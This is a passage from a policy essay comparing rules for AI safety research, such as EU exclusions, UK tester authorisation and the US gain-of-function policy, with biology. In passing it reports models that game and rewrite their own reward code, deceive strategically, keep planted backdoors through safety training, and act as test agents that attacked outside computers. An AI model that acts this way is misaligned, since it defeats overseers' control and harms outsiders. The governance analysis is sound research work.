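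The benefit-fraud example fits a model that a whole company depends on well, but fits a prototype that a few researchers are trying out poorly. A sensible rule would depend on whether the staff are studying the model or using it for their ordinary work. Neither the Act nor the guidelines make this distinction.

The answer matters little for the ban on manipulation, because a coding assistant is unlikely to manipulate its users into serious harm. The larger problem is that Article 2(8) sets no conditions on how a developer tests. It treats tests in a sealed network the same as tests with open internet access, unless the latter count as real-world testing. In the cyber incidents of summer 2026, agents reached outsiders even though nobody had planned to test on them. A European laboratory in the same position could argue that it was doing ordinary pre-release work. Voluntary schemes such as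 the Deception Research Levels would add precautions at this stage, but a developer does not have to follow one to qualify for the exclusion.

### Duties to test

The same Act pushes developers towards this research. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (in practice, the most capable models) to evaluate them and carry out adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model do harm.

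The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, describes how developers can meet these duties. It lists four risks that developers should always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberoffence and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation covers the risk that a model could help distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make important decisions. Cyberoffence covers large, sophisticated attacks, for instance on power or water supplies.

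The code expects testers to bring out as much of a dangerous ability as a realistic attacker could. It lists model organisms among suitable methods, along with adversarial testing and studies of how much a model helps people. So a developer that refused on principle to elicit manipulation or hacking would have trouble following the code.

A company can decline to sign the code, but it must then show in another way that it meets the Act's duties. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act but left both research exclusions unchanged. Its recitals describe the codes of practice as having "limited legal effect". Following a code does not create a legal presumption that a company complies with the Act, though developers may rely on a code that the authorities have assessed as adequate.

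The ban and the testing duties are compatible in principle. A developer may not sell a model that manipulates people into serious harm, so it needs to test for this before release, and the pre-release exclusion allows it to. In practice, the two can conflict. Testing in a sealed laboratory is clearly safe from the ban but may reveal too little about how real people respond. The developer would learn more by testing on the public, but may then lose the exclusion.

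The US government has made testing voluntary. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a framework for testing the hacking ability of the most advanced American models before their general release. According to Stanciuc, officials finished the framework by the early August deadline and began discussing next steps. Most developers have their own reasons to test, but the company that most needs checking may be the one that declines to take part.

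Governments can also obstruct testing without banning it. The Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give Britain's AI Security Institute their new models before release. It withdrew the request in October 2026, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The institute had the same purpose throughout, but for a time this did not help it get the models.

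### When the test itself produces something illegal

Testers can use invented products to test for manipulation and a practice network to test for hacking. They have no equally harmless way to check whether a model will produce sexual images of children, because if the model complies, the test creates an illegal image.

The EU faced this problem when the omnibus added two bans to Article 5. One covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, and the other covers systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A developer breaks the law by releasing a system that is intended to generate such material, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly generates it and lacks reasonable safeguards. A user breaks the law only by using a system for the purpose of generating it.

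A tester who tries to defeat the safeguards does, in a narrow sense, have that purpose. The EU therefore makes an exception for child abuse material where national law recognises a defence. The recitals give the example of red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave) to check compliance with the ban. The exception would help testers little in countries whose law has no suitable defence. For intimate images of adults, testers can avoid the problem by using pictures of people who have consented.

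Britain's criminal law already forbade making, possessing or sharing AI-generated child abuse images. In November 2025, Home Office minister Hanson (2025) wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that companies were "legally blocked" from testing whether their models could produce such images, or faced significant legal risk if they tried. Developers could not find out when their safeguards failed or whether a repair had worked. The law was meant to protect children, but because it banned the output itself, it made safer models harder to build.

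Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give testers a defence. The defence can cover investigating whether someone has made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, and testing whether a technology could be used that way. Prohibited material includes child abuse images, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. It also includes some text, since Hanson's letter mentions models that give advice on grooming.

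### Permission for named testers

The British defence requires the tester to have both a good purpose and the Secretary of State's authorisation. A researcher without authorisation would have no protection under section 111, even if an authorised researcher ran the same test for the same reason.

The government can attach conditions to each authorisation, change them, charge fees to cover its costs, and suspend or withdraw permission. It can also make breaking a condition an offence punishable by a fine. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* explains that these conditions are likely to be technical and will have to change as AI does. The government promised strict mandatory safeguards in the debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). The law therefore restricts testing by its purpose, its method and who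 carries it out.

Parliament has to approve the regulations, but not the individual authorisations. The memorandum compares choosing a tester to a contractual or regulatory decision and argues that ministers need to make such decisions quickly. But this gives one minister a great deal of control over who can check the industry's products. The minister may authorise civil servants as well as outsiders. The UK Government's factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), refers to permission for "relevant organisations", so an independent researcher may find it hard to get authorised.

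Critics of Britain's planned defence for hackers objected to a similar reliance on accredited people. The case for it is stronger here because few groups need to run these tests, the images can harm real children whose likeness they use, and an offender caught with them would have a strong motive to claim to be a researcher. An authorised tester also knows before starting that the work is lawful, while an American hacker who relies on a prosecutor's discretion does not.

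Section 112 of the same Act lists the offences to which the defence can apply, but the list omits the offence in section 99. That section makes it a crime to make, adapt or supply a tool for creating fake intimate images, if a reasonable person would consider that the tool was for that use. A safety team that removed the safeguards from an image model might worry about committing this offence, although a reasonable person would probably take into account that the team restricted access to the model. The Secretary of State can add the offence to the list by regulation.

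Sections 111 and 112 came into force on 29 June 2026, but they only give the government the power to create the defence. A company cannot use the defence until regulations are in force and it has its own authorisation. The list includes a further offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI tool adapted to create child abuse images, which carries up to five years in prison. That offence had not come into force by August 2026, so the government could still authorise testers before it did. The older offences that had blocked the testing were in force throughout.

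## The three tests applied to the same evaluations

Britain's planned defence for people who test image models depends on their purpose, their methods and who they are, so it is hard to tell what each condition achieves on its own. The table below applies a purpose test, an outcome test and a method test separately to six of the AI projects.

The results depend on how strict each test is, and this section uses moderately strict versions. A project passes the purpose test if its design fits the aim of measuring or reducing a danger. It passes the outcome test if it neither causes serious harm nor makes such harm much easier for someone else to cause. It passes the method test if the team kept the danger away from outsiders and got consent from the people it experimented on.

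| Project | Purpose | Outcome | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund test for lying | Pass | Probably pass | Pass |
| OpenAI's retraining of gpt-oss | Disputed | Fail | Pass |
| *Sleeper Agents* | Pass | Disputed | Pass |
| British study of persuasive models | Pass | Disputed | Pass |
| Zurich experiment on Reddit | Pass | Probably pass | Fail |
| AISI's cyber test of July 2026 | Pass | Disputed | Fail |

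No project clearly fails the purpose test, not even the two that went most wrong. The Zurich team wanted to know whether AI could reduce polarisation, and AISI exists to find dangers. The test might exclude an applicant who cannot explain what a project measures, but it would not have protected the people on Reddit or the maintainer on GitHub.

Reviewers could disagree about OpenAI's purpose because the study estimated a danger and also helped the company decide to release a product. The study would fail a test that allowed only research purposes, as the EU's exclusion does with the word "sole". That would be a bad rule for evaluations because the models that most need testing are the ones companies are about to sell.

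The same study fails the outcome test. It produced a model that beat human experts on questions about biological threats and refused almost nothing. OpenAI kept the model's weights private, but that is a matter of method, which doesn't count under a pure outcome test. If a regulator had applied the test in advance, OpenAI could not have learned what an attacker might do with a model that it would be unable to recall once released.

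For *Sleeper Agents*, the answer depends on whether the outcome is the models or the paper. The models wrote bad code, but no real user received it. A company that wanted to plant a hidden fault could learn from the paper that standard safety training leaves it in place, but so could everyone who relies on that training. For the persuasion study, the answer depends on the size of the effect, and nobody has said how many points a model must shift opinion before it is dangerous. The study would pass more easily if the team had published its results without the conversations that others could use to train another persuasive model.

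The outcome test could be applied to either the expected or the actual outcome of AISI's evaluation. AISI expected to produce a harmless comparison of two practice networks, so a reviewer judging by that expectation might have passed the project. But the evaluation resulted in an attack on strangers, and a reviewer judging by that result would probably fail it, even though AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

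The method column is the easiest to agree on, because anyone can check whether the people on Reddit had agreed to take part or whether AISI's agents had open internet access. But the study that produced the most dangerous model in the table passes, because a method test can establish only that a team contained what it made, not whether the team should have made it.

### The American definition with "AI model" in it

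The 2026 American policy denies federal money for work on biological agents if the work "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. Replacing "biological agent" with "AI model" gives a rule that someone could try to apply, although the outcomes need some adapting.

| Outcome for a biological agent | Nearest equivalent for an AI model |
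|---|---|
| More harmful | Better at hacking or deceiving |
| Disrupts immunity or weakens a vaccine | Gets past spam filters, or persuades people who have had a warning |
| Resists treatment or evades detection | Keeps a fault through safety training, or hides it from monitors |
| More stable, transmissible or easier to disperse | Runs on cheaper computers, or copies itself |
| Infects new hosts or tissues | Works in new languages or on new kinds of machine |
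| Makes a population more susceptible | Makes users trust or depend on it |
| Re-creates an extinct agent | Brings back a model that its developer withdrew |

Some of these are ordinary business, since companies constantly make models cheaper to run and teach them new languages. The United States Government counts something as a biological agent only if it can cause disease, damage or other harm. The AI version has no such filter, so even a spelling checker would count as an AI model. The clause about serious harm to society would therefore have to exclude more harmless cases than it does in biology, where it is already vague.

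The policy's exemption for purely computational research is also a problem, because all AI training is computational and a literal translation would exempt everything. In biology, the exemption ends when someone plans to make a germ designed on a computer. The closest equivalent in AI is probably the point at which a model can affect the outside world, through an internet connection or a public release. A faithful translation would exempt experiments on isolated models and regulate connecting or releasing them, which is close to a method test.

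If a regulator dropped that exemption and applied the definition to everything, measuring an existing ability would usually be allowed. A tester who runs a finished model on a practice network isn't trying to give the model a new property, just as a biologist who tests an ordinary strain against an existing drug isn't trying to change the strain.

AISI's test might therefore have been outside the definition, even though its agents attacked real people, because the agents used abilities they already had. AISI had switched off the developers' filters, but those filters are separate from the model. OpenAI removed gpt-oss's safeguards by retraining the model itself, which is more like making a weakened germ dangerous again. A rule about gains in function would probably restrict that experiment, although the retrained model never left the company, and might allow AISI's.

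The word "seeks" covers training a stronger ability. The British persuasion team wanted its models to be more persuasive, so the only remaining question would be whether a gain of a few points could seriously harm society. *Sleeper Agents* could also fall under "achieves", because one kind of safety training taught the models to hide their fault better. After this discovery, their most important, Hubinger and colleagues would then have had to stop and notify their funder within 24 hours.

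The phrase "has a substantial risk of achieving" would be the hardest to apply. Starace and colleagues describe a project in which Denison and colleagues rewarded a model for minor misbehaviour, starting with agreeing with users whether or not they were right. The model then misbehaved in more serious ways that it hadn't been trained on, and sometimes rewrote the code that determined its own reward. A reviewer could not have known beforehand whether the risk was substantial, because the experiment was meant to find that out. Evan Hubinger discusses Denison and colleagues' project alongside *Sleeper Agents* in AXRP's *39* (2024), a podcast episode on model organisms.

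The same difficulty arises with ordinary training. Starace and colleagues cite a finding by Hagendorff that the most capable language models of the time could understand and induce deception, while earlier, weaker ones could not. If harmful abilities tend to grow along with useful ones, every attempt to train a better model has a substantial risk of producing a listed outcome. The definition would then stop the development of advanced AI. Some people may want that, but it is a much larger decision than how to regulate safety research. If the regulator exempted commercial training to avoid this, a company could legally make a model better at deception by accident, but a scientist could not do so in order to study it.

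Releasing the result is often the riskiest of the three activities, but the definition barely covers it, because the definition applies to research and putting weights on a website is not research. The policy suggests that journals "could consider" stricter review for some papers but does not require it. An AI version would need a separate rule for releases, which could be stricter than the one for experiments because a laboratory can still delete a model that no one else has.

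The policy's footnote on medical countermeasures would also be worth adapting for AI. Reviewers could then count the benefit of a better lie detector or monitoring tool, which would help most of the projects in the first table.

### How many models would ship during one review?

The American review body should finish reviewing a borderline project within 90 days where practicable, but an AI company could release four models in seven weeks.

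Four models in seven weeks (49 days) is one every 12.25 days, so the company would release about seven during a 90-day review (90 ÷ 12.25 ≈ 7.3). If the seven weeks run from the first release to the fourth, the three gaps between releases average about 16.3 days, and the company would release about five models during the review (90 ÷ 16.3 ≈ 5.5).

An expedited review takes up to 30 days, long enough for about two releases. In both cases, the period begins only once the reviewers receive a full risk assessment.

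The effect of the delay depends on whether the release has to wait for the test. If it doesn't, five to seven models reach the public before anyone has permission to test whether they can hack or manipulate. If it does, nobody gets an untested model, but users, including defenders who need the models to find flaws in their software, get every model three months late. The company could still release models at the same rate after the initial wait, because several reviews could run at once. Reviewers would be handling five to seven of its models at any time, or roughly 16 to 22 if three companies released at that pace.

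A slower company would have fewer models waiting for review, and closely related models could share one. But experts in a discussion summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said that the speed and structure of testing already lag the development of frontier models, leaving a growing gap between what models can do and what anyone can demonstrate. They were mainly discussing biology, where laboratory skills and variable data make an AI model's contribution hard to measure. A three-month wait before each test would widen that gap.

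The American policy makes it harder to save time by approving a testing procedure once and letting the laboratory use it on each new model. Scientists must halt an approved project if a change in the research or its context raises the risk, and a more capable model raises the risk of almost any hacking test. The rule makes sense, because AISI got into trouble by keeping a procedure that had been safe enough for weaker models. A reasonable compromise would be to recheck the network and the monitoring before testing each new model, which might take a day or two, and repeat the long review only when the test is meant to bring out something different.

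### A rule for people who take public money

The American policy gets its force from federal grants. That works fairly well in biology, where private companies do only a minority of the research on human pathogens. In AI, private companies build most of the leading models and pay for their own tests.

If every country refused public money for projects that met the translated definition, OpenAI could still retrain gpt-oss and Anthropic could still build sleeper agents. AISI is part of the British government, so the rule would bind all its work, including its staff's help with persuasion studies. Public universities would have to obey too. The rule would most affect the people who check the companies' work from outside.

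*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) suggests that outside groups could build model organisms to audit the safety methods companies use internally, and cites a survey that found too little research of this kind. A funding rule would discourage this research further. Under the American policy, an institution that wants federal money for borderline work needs a review committee of at least five experts without conflicts of interest, a named contact official and annual training. A large university can manage that, but a three-person AI group at a small college might choose another subject, or its members might take jobs at a company where the rule doesn't apply.

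The government could instead put pressure on companies through its purchases, as it already threatens to do in its biology policy. An AI company that sells to government departments would take a similar condition seriously, but a company with no government customers could ignore it. The biology policy leaves privately funded research to a working group that will consider regulations and new laws. Any AI rule meant to restrict the leading companies would need to start by regulating privately funded research.

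### Is the comparison with biology fair?

In *Analogous Risks and Lessons for AI Model Red Teaming*, a project for a 2024 course on AI governance, Roberts wondered why gain-of-function research was controversial and highly regulated while deliberately searching for dangerous behaviour in AI models was only encouraged. The difference in treatment is smaller now that California has sued OpenAI over a test. But it may have been partly justified, because the two kinds of research differ in ways that matter for policy.

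The Singapore Consensus compares a model organism to a laboratory mouse with an induced disease, on which scientists can try a treatment before giving it to people. This comparison is more reassuring than one to an enhanced virus, because an escaped sick mouse poses little danger to others. Which comparison fits depends on how capable the model is and what researchers trained it to do. A small model trained to flatter people is like the mouse, while a leading model trained to break into computers is more like the virus.

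**Would the danger exist without the experiment?** Starace and colleagues think deception will appear whether or not anyone studies it. They cite tests by Meinke and colleagues in which models from several companies deceived strategically without being trained to. If they are right, restricting the research would leave the danger in place and remove the chance to prepare for it. The H5N1 experiments were different, because a strain that spread easily between mammals might never have appeared in nature.

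This is a good argument for studying deception in general, but a weaker one for studying a particular technique, such as the method for hiding corporate favours in real bills, which might not have appeared for years if researchers hadn't optimised it. Starace and colleagues also go too far in calling deception a property that "resists every available method of removal". Their evidence for that comes from faults that Hubinger's team planted on purpose. For deception that arose by itself, they cite work by Schoen and colleagues, in which a newer training method reduced the deception but didn't eliminate it. The contrast with biology is also incomplete, because some of the laboratory mutations in H5N1 later turned up in natural viruses.

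Their other argument is that nobody can learn to detect deception without building a deceptive system, just as nobody can develop an antiviral drug without studying a virus. But researchers can study a virus without making it more dangerous, as Lipsitch and Galvani argued against the H5N1 experiments. The equivalent in AI would be to study deceptive models that already exist. That is often possible, but researchers then can't tell how many faults they missed. With a model whose faults were planted, they can check, because someone knows what was planted.

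**How easily can others copy the result?** AI is worse in this respect. A stolen model works as well as the original, and the thief needs computers but no laboratory skills to use it. *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) describes an academic team that left certain viruses, including those that infect humans, out of the training data for a model of genomes. Within a few weeks of the model's publication, other scientists had trained it further on some of the missing kind of data. The precaution achieved very little, even though the people who undid it didn't need bad intentions to do so.

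Defences are also easy to copy. Once somebody has written a tool that detects a hidden fault, every developer can use it the same day, whereas a new vaccine has to be tested and manufactured. This is a reason to publish the defence with the attack, as the Deception Research Levels require for riskier projects. Easy copying doesn't help much when the defence is a software update that thousands of organisations have to install.

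**What happens if something gets out?** Most faulty models can't spread on their own as a virus can, because they do nothing unless someone runs them. Researchers can also often use a harmless stand-in, such as a model that secretly deletes one marked file instead of one that sabotages a power station. Comparing much of this research to a leaking laboratory is therefore unfair.

The comparison with an epidemic fits agents better. In the 2026 incidents, the models' weights stayed where they were, but the agents' actions reached other people's computers, and one agent left instructions that later agents followed. Unlike an epidemic, a company's own agents can be switched off, but the company first has to notice what they are doing. Anthropic took about seven months to find one of its incidents.

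**Do experts agree on which results are dangerous?** Biologists have had a list of worrying effects since 2004, and it has changed little. Even so, they split 12 to 6 over whether one altered virus counted as dangerous. AI researchers have less to start from. The EU's code of practice names broad areas, including cyberoffence and harmful manipulation, but naming them does not settle how much of either is too much.

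One candidate for a common measure is uplift, the extra help a model gives a determined wrongdoer beyond what search engines and ordinary software provide. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends measuring uplift explicitly. It also finds that existing studies, including some by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, had samples that were too small, lacked control groups or used frameworks too different to compare.

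Small samples could make an outcome test misleading as well as imprecise. Suppose 5 of 25 people complete a dangerous task without a model and 10 of 25 complete it with one. The success rate is twice as high with the model, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in eight even if the model made no difference, so the study would report no significant effect. A developer who wanted to pass the test could therefore recruit fewer people. Pannu and colleagues describe a real example in which experts with access to GPT-4 scored higher on all five measures of planning a biological attack, but none of the gains was statistically significant. Models have improved enormously since then, so the example is more useful for judging the method than for judging today's danger.

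Pannu and colleagues still think the AI field can learn from biology. They would concentrate on the worst outcomes, such as a model that makes it much easier to cause a pandemic, and assess them "regardless of human intent". That seems right for biological abilities, where experts have spent decades working out what would be catastrophic. The approach is harder to apply to persuasion, which teachers and health campaigns also use.

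Another weakness of an outcome test is that it depends on forecasting. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), Pannu says of AI's abilities, "We're constantly surprised," and adds that no expert-backed guidance exists even on which biological data is too risky to train on. Starace and colleagues admit that a correct risk level can go out of date, because a technique that takes a lot of work to adapt today may take very little with next year's models. An outcome test for AI would therefore need frequent revision, and reviewers would have to be somewhat wary of their own predictions.

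### Combining the tests

Since each test misses something, a regulator could combine them. The table compares four possible designs, three of them based on laws or policies on other subjects. It assumes that each design applies to all six projects, whoever funds them.

| Design | What it would probably block | What it would let through |
|---|---|---|
| Ban harmful systems, exempt research (like the EU's ban on manipulation) | None of the six | All six, including the secret experiment on Reddit |
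| Ban dangerous gains, review borderline cases (like the American biology policy) | OpenAI's retraining, perhaps *Sleeper Agents* and the persuasion study | The Reddit experiment and AISI's test |
| Allow only authorised testers (like the British law on abuse images) | Any of the six whose team lacked permission | Whatever the authorised testers do, within their conditions |
| Require a research purpose, then set precautions by risk and method | The Reddit experiment and AISI's test, as their teams ran them | The other four, some with limits on release |

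The second and fourth designs would block almost opposite projects. The second, the American approach, stops work that makes a model more dangerous, even in a sealed laboratory. The fourth would allow that work with safeguards, but would stop the two projects that affected people who had not agreed to take part. For current models the fourth seems better, because the harm so far has come from poor containment and missing consent. That could change if a laboratory trained a model so dangerous that a single theft would be catastrophic. No network setting would then give enough assurance, and it would make sense to ban some outcomes outright.

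Under the fourth design, a team would first explain what it wanted to learn and show that the experiment could teach it that. A reviewer would then estimate the worst realistic result, perhaps with something like the Deception Research Levels, and set precautions based on that estimate. The team would have to work on a closed network if it removed a model's safeguards, and get consent from any people it experimented on. If a test produced something much worse than expected, the team would stop and get a new assessment. Releasing the model or the data would require a separate decision.

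OpenAI could have retrained gpt-oss under these rules as long as it guarded the weights. The persuasion team could have run its experiment and published its findings, but might have had to share its conversations only with researchers who identified themselves. Pannu proposes much the same for risky biological data, telling Axios that legitimate researchers should have it but that nobody should post it where downloads can't be traced. AISI could have compared its practice networks without the open internet, and the comparison would have been nearly as good.

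A local committee could approve most projects in days, and outside reviewers would handle only the few at the top of the scale. Finding enough outside reviewers would be hard because many people who understand the leading models work for the companies that make them.

Rules about containment would also prevent some deliberate misuse. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* says that safety training, reports of near misses and physical containment make it easier to notice someone working outside the approved procedure. Similarly, an AI laboratory that records every run to catch a runaway agent may also catch an employee using the unguarded model for fraud. But GovAI regards such measures as a foundation that cannot replace targeted security. They would not stop a criminal who downloads an open-weight model and never applies to a committee.

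Starace and colleagues would presumably leave out the entry condition, because nobody can reliably check a researcher's intentions and the precautions provide most of the protection anyway. But without it, anyone with a secure enough computer could ask for a model that helps with biological weapons. With the condition, reviewers also know what question an experiment is meant to answer, so they can ask whether a safer experiment would answer it. NIH's 1976 guidelines included much the same question for recombinant DNA research. Reviewers could have taken a few minutes to ask AISI why comparing two practice networks required access to the whole internet.
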